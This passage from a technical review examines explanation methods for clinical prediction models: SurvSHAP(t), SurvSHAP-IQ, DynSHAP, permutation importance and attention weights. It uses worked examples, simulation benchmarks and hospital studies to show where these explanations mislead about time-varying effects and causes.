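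When a model updates its prediction at every step, each prediction has its own map. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024), a study of intensive-care patients, adapts TimeSHAP to explain the intermediate predictions as well as the final one. For the patient above, the map would grow from 231 cells at the first step to 465,696 at the last, and the week's maps would hold about 470 million attributions. That is too many to read, so researchers have to aggregate them or choose a moment. A ranking taken from the final map describes only the final prediction, which may come two days after the alarm that called a doctor to the bedside.

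### Shuffles that ignore the outcome

Some software uses a name close to "permutation importance" for a different quantity. The *Feature Permutation* documentation for Captum, a widely used library for explaining neural networks, describes a method that shuffles a feature within a batch of patients and computes the difference between the original and shuffled outputs. This difference measures a change in error only if the user includes an error measure in the function that the software calls. Users can pass the model's raw output instead, but the documentation warns that the result "may or may not provide a meaningful attribution".

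The random ward code from the earlier example shows the difference. Its permutation importance is 0. A patient on ward 1 with high lactate has a prediction of 0.45, and shuffling the ward code many times gives an average prediction of 0.40. Software that tracks the output therefore gives the ward code a score of +0.05, exactly its SHAP value. This score always equals the SHAP value in a model without interactions, provided that the batch serves as the background data.

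When features interact, the output version gives only one part of the SHAP calculation, the change in the prediction when a feature becomes known after all the others. For the patient with high lactate and normal blood pressure, that change is 0, while lactate's SHAP value is +0.05. With or without interactions, the output version is closer to SHAP than to permutation importance, so a study that reports "feature permutation" for a neural network needs to specify what quantity it measured after shuffling.

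Captum's permutation importance shuffles every scalar input separately unless the user supplies a mask that groups them, so a 24-hour record gets a separate score for each variable at each time step. The pseudocode in the documentation subtracts the error after shuffling from the error before, which gives important features negative scores.

### SHAP values for a survival curve

A survival model predicts a probability for every time, so one SHAP value per feature isn't enough to describe its output. Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022), in *SurvSHAP(t)*, define a value for each feature at each time:

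φᵢ(t) = Σ w(K) × [v(K ∪ {i}, t) − v(K, t)]

The weights w(K) are the usual Shapley weights, and v(K, t) is the predicted probability of surviving past t when only the features in K are known. At every time, the values add up to the difference between the patient's curve and the average curve:

S(t | patient) = average S(t) + Σᵢ φᵢ(t)

A negative value means that the feature lowers predicted survival, so the sign is the opposite of that of a SHAP value for risk. Explaining more time points requires no extra model runs, because each run returns the whole survival curve.

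To rank the features for one patient, Krzyziński and colleagues add up the absolute values over follow-up:

ψᵢ = ∫ |φᵢ(t)| dt, from 0 to the last event time

The ranking of features can depend on where follow-up ends. If one feature lowers survival by 10 percentage points in the first year and by nothing later, and another lowers it by 4 points throughout, the first-year averages are 10 and 4, but the five-year averages are 2 and 4. Absolute values also hide a change of direction, for example when a treatment raises survival early and lowers it later. The full curves show both the timing and the direction of each effect. Krzyziński and colleagues also offer a version that divides each value by the total of the absolute values at that time, so that every feature's value lies between −1 and 1.

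SurvSHAP, without the "(t)", and Median-SHAP are different methods from SurvSHAP(t). According to a review of survival explanations by Langbein and colleagues, SurvSHAP groups patients with similar predicted curves, trains a second model to predict the group, and applies ordinary SHAP to that model. Median-SHAP applies to models that predict a survival time. It compares each patient with the median prediction instead of the average, because a few very long survival times can pull the average away from a typical patient. Unlike ordinary SHAP values, its values do not add up exactly.

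### A constant hazard ratio and a changing SHAP value

Suppose a Cox model has two yes-or-no risk factors, and each doubles the hazard at all times. The background is a reference patient with neither factor, so a patient with both has four times the background hazard. If the reference patient's survival at some time is s, one factor lowers it to s² and both lower it to s⁴. The factors are interchangeable, so each gets a SHAP value of (s⁴ − s)/2, half the difference in survival between the two patients.

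| Reference patient's survival | Survival with one factor | Survival with both | SHAP value of each factor, survival scale | SHAP value of each factor, log-hazard scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.656 | −0.122 | +0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.063 | −0.219 | +0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −0.050 | +0.693 |

Suppose a patient has two risk factors that each double the hazard, and the reference patient has neither. On the log-hazard scale, each factor's SHAP value is ln 2, or 0.693, at every time. On the survival scale, it starts at zero, falls to about −0.236 when the reference patient's survival is 63%, and then returns towards zero. A doctor looking at the survival plot could conclude that the risk factor stops mattering after some years, although it still doubles the hazard. The effect on survival shrinks because the survival of the patient with both factors is already close to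 zero while the reference patient's is still falling, so the gap between them narrows.

Both columns are correct, but for different questions. The survival scale shows how much the factor lowers this patient's chance of being alive at a given time. The log-hazard scale shows how the factor enters the model and whether its effect changes with time.

### Interactions that come from the scale

The order in which the factors become known also matters on the survival scale. Each factor's effect on survival depends on whether the other is present, even though the model has no interaction term. When the reference patient's survival is 0.9, the first factor to become known lowers it by 0.09 and the second by a further 0.154. When the reference patient's survival is 0.5, the first lowers it by 0.25 and the second by only a further 0.188.

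This is an example of the result about Cox models that Langbein and colleagues proved in 2026. The result arises because converting a log-hazard to a hazard or a survival probability turns addition into multiplication. In the example, each factor doubles the hazard, so the first adds one times the reference hazard and the second adds two times.

Their method, SurvSHAP-IQ, gives each pair of features its own term, like the extensions of SHAP described earlier, but calculates it separately for each chosen time. The terms in the example are as follows.

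| Reference patient's survival | Each factor alone | The pair | Total difference in survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.090 | −0.064 | −0.244 |
| 0.5 | −0.250 | +0.063 | −0.438 |
| 0.1 | −0.090 | +0.080 | −0.100 |

The pair's interaction term changes sign when the reference patient's survival falls to about 62%. Before then, the two factors together lower survival by more than the sum of their separate effects. Afterwards they lower it by less, because survival cannot fall below zero. Someone who looked only at the later part of the plot might call the factors redundant, although they are independent in the model.

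Langbein and colleagues explained a boosted-tree model that predicts survival with uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye, from nine numerical features. A small tumour diameter and a low rate of cell division each raised predicted survival, but their interaction was negative, which they take to suggest redundancy in the model. Part of this interaction may come from measuring effects on the survival scale. If two factors each independently halve the hazard and the reference patient's survival is 0.5, the first raises survival by 21 percentage points and the second by a further 13, so the interaction is −0.07. Repeating the analysis on the log-hazard scale would show how much of the interaction the model had learned.

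The theory behind the method, SurvFD, splits the model's output into a term for each feature, each pair and each larger set, and separates the terms that change with time from those that don't. If the features are independent and the log-hazard is a sum of separate effects, SurvFD correctly identifies which effects change with time. This is harder when an interaction changes with time. For example, if a drug raises the hazard only in smokers, by an amount that grows each year, its average effect over smokers and non-smokers also grows, so the drug gets a time-varying term of its own. On the hazard and survival scales, the effects of larger sets that contain both the drug and smoking can also appear to vary with time when they do not.

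When features are correlated, a conditional calculation can give credit to a feature the model ignores, as it did with BMI. If the ignored feature is correlated with one whose effect changes over time, it can look like a time-varying risk factor.

Langbein and colleagues recommend reporting pairwise interactions for any model that may go beyond additive effects, and note that only the log-hazard scale shows the interactions as the model contains them. That scale suits developers, but the survival scale is still the natural one for a patient who wants to know the chance of being alive in five years, and the pairwise interactions then need their own explanation. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of features. Exact values are feasible for up to about ten features, and the approximation that worked best needs more sampled feature sets than there are interaction terms.

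### Permutation importance over time

Permutation importance adapts to survival models by changing the measure of error. Spytek, Krzyziński and colleagues (2023), in *survex*, describe a software package that uses the Brier score at each time t by default:

Iⱼ(t) = (1/K) Σₖ BSⱼₖ(t) − BS(t)

BS(t) is the original score at time t, and BSⱼₖ(t) is the score after the k-th shuffle of feature j. The formula in the paper's supplement subtracts in the opposite order, which would give important features negative values. A patient still under observation at t counts as alive, and one who died before t counts as dead. The weight that corrects for censoring depends on the time. If 80% of patients would still be under follow-up at one year, each patient known to be alive then counts 1.25 times.

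The result is a curve for each feature, and like the SHAP curve it can rise and fall even when the hazard ratio is constant. Suppose the model is exactly right, each of the two Cox risk factors doubles the hazard, and half of patients have each factor, independently of the other. Each factor's permutation importance is then 0.008 when the reference patient's survival is 0.9, 0.024 when it is 0.5, and 0.002 when it is 0.1.

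In their review, Langbein and colleagues explain that such curves vary even for features with constant effects because survival predictions change with time, features can influence early and late events differently, and the share of censored patients grows. In their breast cancer data, a Cox model and a random survival forest both relied on their main features mostly between 500 and 2,200 days. Such a peak can mean that the features matter most during that period, or only that the predictions differ most then.

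Users can replace the Brier score with the C-index, which gives one number per feature for the whole of follow-up. The C-index depends only on the order of the patients' risk scores, so this version misses any change in the predictions that leaves that order the same.

Permutation importance measured by the C-index misses changes in timing. survex calculates a patient's risk score by adding up the cumulative hazard at selected times. Suppose the cumulative hazards at one and five years are 0.4 and 0.8 with surgery, and 0.2 and 1.0 without. Both pairs add up to 1.2, so shuffling the surgery column changes no risk score and its C-index importance is 0. But predicted survival is 67% with surgery and 82% without at one year, and 45% and 37% at five years. If half of patients have surgery and the predictions are right, shuffling the column raises the Brier score by 0.011 at one year and 0.003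 at five.

Permutation importance based on the C-index does not measure the size of an effect. If a model has a single yes-or-no feature, it ranks patients the same way whether that feature raises the predicted hazard by 10% or tenfold, so the feature's importance is the same in both cases.

Correlated features cause the same problems as before, and Spytek and colleagues advise caution when interpreting the permutation importance of such features. In their review, Langbein and colleagues also adapt refitting and a form of conditional permutation to survival models. The conditional method replaces a feature with an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about the outcome.

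A permutation importance score describes only the model it was computed on, whichever error measure is used. Wan, Mi and colleagues (*An Interpretable Deep Learning Framework for Biomarker Discovery*, 2025) took a permutation test that gives each feature a p-value and extended it to several survival models. They ran it on data from 4,668 patients with liver cancer, using 100 random splits. The test consistently selected age as important only when it used their neural network. With a Cox model or a random survival forest, it frequently missed age and the liver fibrosis score. After feature selection, the three models ranked patients almost equally well, with C-indices of 0.785, 0.780 and 0.774. Wan and colleagues count the selection of age in their network's favour, because age is an established risk factor. The results also show that models of nearly equal accuracy can depend on different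 features.

### Survival networks that read a patient's history

Some survival models take a time series as input and output a curve, so an explanation has to specify a measurement, an hour and a prediction horizon. DynSHAP, a method by Anokhina and colleagues, divides the history into time bins, averages each measurement within each bin, and treats each average as a feature. It then calculates SHAP values separately for each horizon. For the sepsis model's 1,156 inputs and ten horizons, it would produce 11,560 attributions per patient.

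DynSHAP is meant to assign zero to any time bin in which staff did not record the measurement. This keeps the map uncluttered, but a doctor's decision not to order a test can be informative, and some networks receive a marker for missing values. The map can show the contribution of a missing test only if that marker is treated as a separate feature.

Dynamic-DeepHit is one such network, and it also has an attention layer. As Anokhina and colleagues describe it, a recurrent network reads the patient's visits, and the attention layer combines this history into one list of numbers, the context vector. A separate subnetwork for each type of event receives the context vector, the latest measurements and their missing-value markers. A final softmax turns the subnetworks' outputs into probabilities of each event at each time.

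This design also limits what the attention weights can explain, beyond the mixing of visits in the hidden states. The latest measurements reach the subnetworks without passing through the attention layer, so the weights cannot show how much the prediction depends on them compared with the history. If the newest bilirubin result drives the prediction, a heat map of the weights may still highlight a visit from three years ago.

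The context vector is also the same for every horizon and type of event, so a patient has one set of attention weights for predictions at one month and at five years, and for death from liver disease and from other causes. SurvSHAP(t) and DynSHAP give different values for each horizon. Gradient-weighted attention could too, if the analyst takes the gradient of survival at a chosen time, but it would still leave out the direct route from the latest measurements to the prediction.

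Attention layers in survival networks can also combine the parts of an image. Langbein and colleagues trained a network to predict survival on data from 990 patients with breast cancer, using eight clinical features and microscope slides cut into an average of 523 patches. An attention layer weighted the patches, and the network merged the result with the clinical data. For one patient, at 4.24 years, the patches with the largest attention weights also had large SHAP values.

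That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Langbein and colleagues kept the calculation manageable by computing SHAP values only for the eight clinical features and the six patches with the highest attention weights. The comparison could show that a heavily weighted patch had little effect, but it could not identify an influential patch among the hundreds with lower weights.

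## Simulations in which the right answer is known

SHAP and attention weights can give the same explanation for a microscope slide and both be wrong, and researchers can't check them against a record of the inputs the trained network relied on, because none exists. In a simulation, researchers at least know the rule that generated the patient data.

The simulation's rule determines what causes the outcome, but the model may use something else to predict it. Suppose that only infection raises the risk of death, doctors give antibiotics to most infected patients, and the model sees the antibiotics but not the infection. The model will rely on the antibiotics. An attribution that gives them all the credit describes the model correctly, but it misidentifies the cause of death.

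Many simulations assume that a model uses the signal planted in the data. Baer (2026) gives the usual reasoning in *xaitimesynth*, a paper on software for generating test series. If a planted signal is the only thing that separates two groups, and the model tells them apart accurately, it probably uses the signal. The reasoning fails if the generator leaves an accidental clue. For example, if the generator adds a bump to one group's series and then rescales every series to the same mean, the rest of each series with a bump shifts down, and a model can recognise the group without using the bump.

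*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) avoids part of this problem by running SHAP on the program that generated the data. This gives the correct SHAP values for that program, but a trained model may have learned different patterns, as the paper notes.

### Planted signals in time series

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020), an early large test of this kind, used 70 artificial datasets. Each series had 50 features over 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. The program added 1 to a chosen block of cells in one group and subtracted 1 from it in the other, and the remaining cells were background noise. Ten explanation methods scored every cell for recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks. They included three approximations of SHAP and the version of feature permutation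 that tracks the model's output and ignores the outcome. The results cover networks that classified more than 95% of cases correctly.

The methods usually found the right time steps but gave nearly every feature at those steps a high score. The type of network affected the results more than the choice of method, and in many cases the scores were about as good as random ones. For one common recurrent network, masking the highest-ranked inputs did not clearly lower accuracy more than masking random inputs.

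Some of the apparent failure may come from how the explanations were scored. In the larger layouts, more than 875 cells carry the signal. If the background noise has a variance of 1, the sum of nine of those cells averages +9 or −9, with a standard deviation of 3, so a network that reads only nine would be right about 99.9% of the time. An explanation that correctly highlighted those nine would seem to have missed hundreds. Ismail and colleagues accept that a model may not need all the informative cells, but this can't explain high scores for cells that carry no signal.

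They also found that the methods whose top-ranked cells caused the steepest fall in accuracy when removed often did worst at identifying the planted block. This is a reason for caution about deletion tests on real records, which assume that a steep fall marks a good explanation.

The proposed remedy scores time and features separately. It masks one whole time step and records how much the attribution map changes. Within the time steps that matter, it then masks one feature at a time. Each cell's final score is the product of the two results. For a convolutional network and a block that moved from case to case, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.225 to 0.335 for plain gradients. Deep SHAP, one of the SHAP approximations, scored 0.288. The extra masking makes each map much slower to compute.

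The 2020 benchmark included transformers but did not test their attention weights as explanations. Later simulations that tested them produced mixed results. In *Why Attention Fails* (2025), a transformer called PatchTST had to predict a series driven by occasional events, and its attention did not focus on the stretches where the events occurred. PatchTST had not learned the rule behind the events either, so the test is weak evidence about whether attention reveals what a successful model uses. In *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* (2025), PatchTST's weights roughly marked the important times, but those of another transformer, iTransformer, did not. This is unsurprising because iTransformer treats each variable's whole history as one position, so its weights compare variables rather than times.

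### A risk factor whose effect reverses

SurvSHAP(t) gives each feature a SHAP value at every time on the survival curve. Krzyziński and colleagues tested it on 1,000 simulated patients with five features. One yes-or-no feature lowered the hazard at first and raised it later, three features had constant effects, and one was random noise. About a third of the patients were censored.

The first feature's effect on the log-hazard is −0.9 + 0.1t + 0.9 ln(t). This crosses zero at about t = 2, but survival depends on the hazard accumulated so far, so patients with the feature have a better chance of survival than those without it until about t = 5. A correct explanation on the survival scale should therefore change sign well after the effect on the hazard does.

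The experiment used a Cox model, in which every effect is constant over time, and a random survival forest, which can learn effects that change. The integrated Brier score, which averages the Brier score over follow-up, was 0.097 for the forest and 0.167 for the Cox model. The forest's better score may partly reflect overfitting, since the models were fitted and explained on the same 1,000 patients.

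To check whether the explanations showed the reversal, the team counted the patients for whom a feature's value was above zero for more than 5% of the period and below zero for more than 5% of it.

| Feature | True effect on the hazard | Patients with a sign change, forest | Patients with a sign change, Cox model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverses | 95.4% | 0% |
| 2 | Constant | 12.7% | 0% |
| 3 | Constant | 15.4% | 7.2% |
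| 4 | Constant | 27.4% | 6.6% |
| 5 | None (noise) | 48.1% | 1.5% |

In the first row, SurvSHAP(t) describes the model it was given. The reversal was in the data both times, but the Cox model could not learn it, and its explanation did not show it. A researcher could use SurvSHAP(t) to check whether a survival model has learned an effect that changes over time.

The other rows show that a sign change is weak evidence of a reversal. In the forest, the noise feature changed sign in almost half of patients, because its values lie so close to zero that small fluctuations can flip them. Krzyziński and colleagues add that the forest assigned part of the changing effect to other features, as one might expect from a model that has to learn the pattern from data. The test counts signs regardless of size, so a researcher looking for reversals in real data would also need to set a minimum size for the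 effect.

Even the Cox model has a few sign changes, although all its effects are constant. These can come from the survival scale. The average of many patients' curves falls quickly at first, because high-risk patients die early, and slowly later, when mostly low-risk patients remain. The curve of a patient with a middle value of a feature can therefore be above the average early on and below it later.

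The scale also affects what counts as the right answer in a simulation. Langbein and colleagues tested their theory of this effect on ten rules of increasing complexity for three features, and the exact attributions behaved as the theory predicts. They then trained models on one of the rules with interactions, and a boosted-tree model's attributions on the survival scale looked much like those for the rule itself. The boosted model ranked patients better than a Cox model without interactions, with a C-index of 0.70 against 0.66.

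### Grading one explanation by another

Krzyziński and colleagues also compared SurvSHAP(t) with SurvLIME, an earlier method. SurvLIME generates artificial patients similar to the one whose prediction it is explaining, fits a Cox model that imitates the original model's predictions for them, and reports the Cox coefficients. It gives one number per feature for the whole follow-up period, so it cannot show a reversal.

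The comparison used two simulated datasets of 1,000 patients, in which only two of five features mattered. The features were centred on zero in the first dataset and had non-zero averages in the second. For Cox models, the team treated the absolute size of each coefficient multiplied by the patient's value as the truth. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | SurvLIME | SurvSHAP(t) |
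|---|---|---|
| Features centred on zero | 0.763 | 0.917 |
| Features not centred on zero | 0.454 | 0.745 |

This benchmark measures how far a feature's value is from zero, whereas SHAP measures how far it is from the average. In the second dataset, the most important feature has an average of −8 and a coefficient of −0.15, so a patient with a value of −8 gets an importance of 1.2 from the benchmark and roughly 0 from SHAP. This mismatch probably explains part of SurvSHAP(t)'s lower score on that dataset, and it makes SurvSHAP(t)'s lead over SurvLIME more convincing.

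A random survival forest has no coefficients that give the true ranking, so the team used permutation importance as the reference, with the integrated Brier score as the error. They then counted how often each method gave each feature each rank across 100 patients. SurvSHAP(t) mostly followed the permutation ranking, while SurvLIME's rankings for the first dataset were close to random.

Agreement with permutation importance is a poor test of a local explanation, because permutation importance gives one ranking for the whole group. In the first dataset, the two features that matter have coefficients of 0.1 and −0.15. The second feature contributes more to a patient's risk only if its value is more than two-thirds as large as the first's, which holds for about 63% of patients. If the forest had learned the rule, a perfect local method would contradict the permutation ranking for the other 37%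 and score worse as a result.

The two methods can also share an error. Both fill in values from other patients without regard to the rest of the record, which can create impossible patients. If the model behaves oddly for those patients, both methods may overrate the same feature and still agree. When they disagree, the comparison can't show which one is wrong. The stronger evidence against SurvLIME is that it rated all five features in the simulation almost equally when only two mattered, and this evidence doesn't depend on permutation importance.

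The paper also uses permutation importance as the benchmark in its heart failure example, where there is no known rule to check against. The data cover 299 patients in Faisalabad, Pakistan, and eight features. The integrated Brier score was 0.093 for a forest and 0.152 for a Cox model. Shuffling ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) raised the forest's score by 0.0456, and shuffling creatinine raised it by 0.0454. SurvSHAP(t) ranked one of these two first in 260 cases. In the Cox model, SurvSHAP(t) most often ranked age first, in line with the permutation ranking, while SurvLIME most often ranked blood sodium first, which permutation importance placed third from last.

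SurvSHAP(t) and permutation importance tend to agree on this dataset, but these results can't show that either is correct. The curves are more useful because they reveal changes that a single importance score would hide. For one patient, the effect of ejection fraction on the forest's prediction grew over time. The two models' explanations for that patient also differed, for instance on platelets. Krzyziński and colleagues suggest that a doctor could use such differences to decide which prediction is more adequate. That seems optimistic, since a worse prediction can still have a plausible explanation.

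### Modelling dependence over time

DynSHAP, which gives a SHAP value to each measurement in each time bin, has both a marginal version and a conditional one that predicts missing cells from the previous time step. Anokhina and colleagues tested them on 2,000 simulated patients with irregular visits. The rule had four features:

- a biomarker that changed slowly, so that each value resembled the one before, and that strongly raised the hazard;
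- a treatment that began at a random time for some patients and strongly lowered the hazard;
- a fixed risk factor with a small effect;
- a noise feature with no effect.

They trained two survival networks on the data, Dynamic-DeepHit and DySurv. DySurv compresses the patient's history into a short list of numbers before predicting risk. As the correct answer, they used conditional SHAP values calculated from the exact distributions that had generated the patients. The test therefore measures how well each method recovers one particular description of the model. It ought to favour the conditional version, which tries to estimate those same values.

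The table reports the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors, and the mean absolute error, which does not. As a control, the team also scored random noise.

| Method | DySurv, root mean squared | DySurv, mean absolute | Dynamic-DeepHit, root mean squared | Dynamic-DeepHit, mean absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional DynSHAP | 0.0032 | 0.0005 | 0.0273 | 0.0131 |
| Marginal DynSHAP | 0.0064 | 0.0019 | 0.0135 | 0.0057 |
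| Random noise | 0.0077 | 0.0061 | 0.0265 | 0.0195 |

Modelling dependence over time halved the root mean squared error for DySurv but doubled it for Dynamic-DeepHit, where it did no better than random noise. By mean absolute error, the conditional version still beat the noise on Dynamic-DeepHit, which suggests it got most cells roughly right and a few badly wrong.

Anokhina and colleagues suspect that Dynamic-DeepHit did not learn the linear correlations in the data. Alternatively, the conditional version's linear predictions may suit the biomarker but not the treatment. A patient is either treated or not, but the method can supply a treatment value of 0.4. If such values strongly affect a network's output, its attributions would be poor.

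The conditional version succeeded on DySurv, but DySurv predicted these patients' survival poorly. Its integrated Brier score was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a model would score by giving everybody a 50% chance of survival at every time. Dynamic-DeepHit, on which the conditional version failed, predicted well, with a score of 0.140.

In a separate check, the team used an additive linear model and data with no dependence over time, for which a simple formula gives the exact SHAP values. The marginal versions matched the formula almost perfectly. The conditional version had an error of about 0.05, probably because its regressions fitted chance correlations. Modelling dependence can therefore make SHAP values less accurate when the data have none. The conditional version also gave less stable attributions on two of the three datasets when the team added small amounts of noise to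 the inputs.

On real records the correct answer is unknown. In the liver disease records, marginal SHAP credited only the last visit, while conditional SHAP did not. Those records come from a Mayo Clinic trial of 312 patients between 1974 and 1984, and the network was Dynamic-DeepHit. A deletion test removed groups of cells in order of importance and measured the average change in the prediction. Both versions of SHAP scored 0.0674, and a random order scored 0.0378. Both rankings therefore contain real information, but the test can't show which is right about the visits.

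One reason may be that the test removed correlated cells together and summed their attributions to get each group's importance. If all of a patient's bilirubin readings fall into one group, a map gets the same score whether it credits the last reading or all of them. The simulated data fit this explanation. For DySurv, both versions scored 0.0213 in the deletion test, although one had half the error of the other against the known answer. Dynamic-DeepHit also sends the latest measurements directly to its final layers, so it could plausibly rely heavily on the last visit.

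A third dataset contained 500 simulated records, based on real patients, for predicting the risk of multiple sclerosis. For DySurv, removing random groups of cells changed the predictions as much as removing the groups that either version ranked highest. One patient's map for Dynamic-DeepHit showed that a code for "medical observation and evaluation" raised the predicted risk. People who are developing the disease see doctors more often, but, as Anokhina and colleagues point out, observation does not cause it.

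### Right about the model, wrong about the cause

Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*, tested whether an extremely accurate model learns the causes of illness and whether its explanation then reveals them. They simulated 100,000 children followed from birth to 16, with yearly counts of three kinds of adversity, labelled Loss, SES and Dynamic, and three fixed features such as the mother's age. They used twelve rules to determine who became ill. For each rule, they trained six types of model, including a recurrent network with attention, and explained the models with SHAP.

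SHAP recovered simple rules. When Loss events raised the risk most in the first two years and less later, the plots showed Loss as the only influential feature, with larger effects at younger ages. Under a harder rule, a child became ill if the first Dynamic event came before the first Loss event. SHAP maps for two children fitted this rule, but plots for the whole population showed only that both kinds of event mattered and did not show that their order mattered.

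The hardest version of that rule added that SES events protected the child. One convolutional network reached an F1 score of 0.996, so it must have reproduced the rule for nearly all children. Yet for a child who became ill, SHAP gave all the Dynamic events in this network negative values, as if they had protected the child. In a boosted-tree model, SHAP gave some Dynamic events positive values and others negative ones, though only the first event mattered. We can expect SHAP to give later events some credit, because its calculation also includes cases where the first event is unknown, but the negative values are harder to defend.

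Carriero and colleagues created a case in which SHAP describes the model correctly but misleads anyone looking for causes. They simulated 20,000 hospital patients in whom smoking caused kidney disease, age raised the risk, and insulin had no effect. They then trained boosted trees to diagnose kidney disease from smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescription. On 100,000 new patients, the model had an AUC of 0.80 and was well calibrated. They calculated SHAP values against a background of 5,000 patients. Insulin ranked first and smoking last, and older age was associated with a lower predicted risk.

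Smoking came last because it acted only through hypertension, so it added little or nothing to the prediction once the model included blood pressure. Despite its low rank, stopping people from smoking would still prevent some of the disease.

The association between age and kidney disease reversed because the data contained only hospital patients. Older age and kidney disease both make admission more likely, and selecting patients on a shared effect of two variables distorts the association between them (collider bias). Suppose 5% of 1,000 younger people and 10% of 1,000 older people have the disease, and the hospital admits half of everyone who has it. Among people without the disease, it admits 2% of the young and 20% of the old, who have more illnesses of other kinds. The hospital then has 25 younger patients with the disease and 19 without, and 50 older patients with it and 180 without.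 The disease is twice as common in older people overall, but among admitted patients, 57% of the younger ones have it, compared with 22% of the older ones.

The model's lower risk estimates for older patients are therefore correct, as long as hospitals use it on similar wards. Its predictions would probably be misleading for people outside hospital. Carriero and colleagues conclude that an effect in an unexpected direction does not necessarily mean the model is faulty, and that explanations are a poor way to judge whether a model makes medical sense.

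Insulin ranked first because it was a proxy for diabetes, which the data did not record. Diabetes causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin. A doctor who read the plot as advice might stop the insulin, which would do nothing for the kidneys and could seriously harm the patient.

Permutation importance has the same problem. Suppose half of patients have diabetes, 80% of them take insulin and nobody else does, and kidney disease affects 40% of people with diabetes and 10% of the rest. A model that uses only insulin correctly predicts 40% for those who take it and 15% for those who don't. SHAP gives a patient on insulin +15 percentage points. Shuffling insulin raises the Brier score by 0.03, so insulin also looks important by permutation importance. If the hospital starts recording diabetes, a retrained model no longer has to use insulin as a predictor, and both measures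 fall to 0, although nothing about insulin has changed. Permutation importance would also rank smoking low in the simulation. It would show no direction for age, so a reader would probably assume the usual one.

Attention weights are trained for accurate prediction, and attending to a proxy for diabetes improves a network's predictions as much as attending to a cause. The weights also have no sign, so they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. Conditional SHAP would assign some importance to smoking because smokers more often have hypertension, but it would also assign some to any harmless habit that smokers share.

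Some methods try to account for causes when they assign credit to features. *Causal SHAP* (2025) does this by estimating the causal structure from the data. In a simulation of lung cancer with four features, it correctly gave coffee drinking zero credit, while KernelSHAP did not. In a simulation of cardiovascular disease, it had the lowest error of six versions of SHAP, but it still put the effect of diet at 0.24 when the true effect was 0.55. The other five versions gave values from −0.55 to 2.40. Each simulation had only 1,000 records and at most five features. Like the causal versions of SHAP described earlier, such methods depend on a causal diagram, which Carriero and colleagues say is rarely available for clinical models.

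## Experiments on hospital time series

Researchers mainly use two tests to check explanations on hospital records. A deletion test checks whether an explanation is faithful to one trained network. In a retraining test, researchers train the network again from new random starting values and compare the two copies' explanations for the same patient. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other, which is why one research team recommended attention for hospital networks while another called it unreliable.

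### Scoring a deletion test

Fan and colleagues score their deletion tests with two measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in predicted probability when they delete the features that an explanation ranks as relevant. Sufficiency is the drop when they keep only those features. A faithful explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

Suppose a network predicts a 60% risk of death for a patient, and an explanation identifies lactate and respiratory rate as relevant. Without those two, the predicted risk falls to 30%, so comprehensiveness is 0.30. With only those two, it is 50%, so sufficiency is 0.10. Fan and colleagues multiply comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency, which gives 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. Another explanation of the same prediction, with a comprehensiveness of 0.15 and a sufficiency of 0.35, would score about 0.10.

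Repeated data can distort this score. Suppose software copies one high lactate result into all 24 hours, and the network predicts a high risk if any of the 24 values is high. An explanation that ranks 23 of the values as relevant and one as irrelevant scores 0, because the remaining value is enough to keep the prediction high. An explanation that ranks all 24 as relevant gets full credit.

Negative attributions cause a different problem. If a normal blood pressure lowers the predicted risk, deleting it raises the prediction, and the test counts this as a negative drop. A program that ranks SHAP values by absolute size would delete such a feature early, which would lower SHAP's score. Gradient-weighted attention discards negative products, so it would tend to rank the feature low and avoid this penalty.

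### Three networks and three tasks

Fan and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from a hospital in Boston, to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The inputs were diagnosis codes and laboratory results, with the time between them. For each task they trained a recurrent network called StageNet, a transformer, and StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet. They explained the predictions for about 1,000 randomly chosen samples per task, because SHAP and LIME were too slow to run on more.

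LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions for altered copies of one patient's record. Integrated gradients changes the inputs in small steps from a reference record to the patient's real one and adds up the gradients along the way. DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference record back through the layers, and GIM adjusts the gradients to suit attention layers. SHAP was computed with KernelSHAP. Gradient-weighted attention needs an attention layer, so it ran on only six of the nine combinations of network and task. The table shows how often each method had the higher combined score.

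| Method | Beat SHAP | Beat a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP | – | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 2 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

Gradient-weighted attention also beat integrated gradients in 4 of 6 combinations. Fan and colleagues attributed its weaker result on the transformer that predicted length of stay to poor training, since that network was right only 24% of the time, compared with 59% for StageNet.

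The evidence that SHAP rankings contain real information is strong. If SHAP were no better than random, it would beat a random ranking in all nine comparisons only about once in 500 tries. The evidence that the other two methods beat SHAP is weaker. If each comparison were a coin toss, gradient-weighted attention would beat SHAP in at least five of six about 11% of the time, and integrated gradients would do so in at least seven of nine about 9% of the time. The nine combinations also share patients and network designs, so they are not independent. Counting wins also treats a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 0.20.

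The comparison included neither raw attention weights nor permutation importance. Its support for attention therefore applies only to the gradient-weighted version.

The study recommends adding attention layers to recurrent networks, partly because it found that they did not reduce accuracy. However, the AUC for predicting death fell from 0.958 with StageNet to 0.944 with StageAttn. For ketoacidosis, which both networks predicted poorly, the F1 score fell from 0.17 to 0.06. F1 is unstable for such a rare condition, but a hospital would want to check this drop before changing its network to get better explanations.

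### What SHAP costs on hospital data

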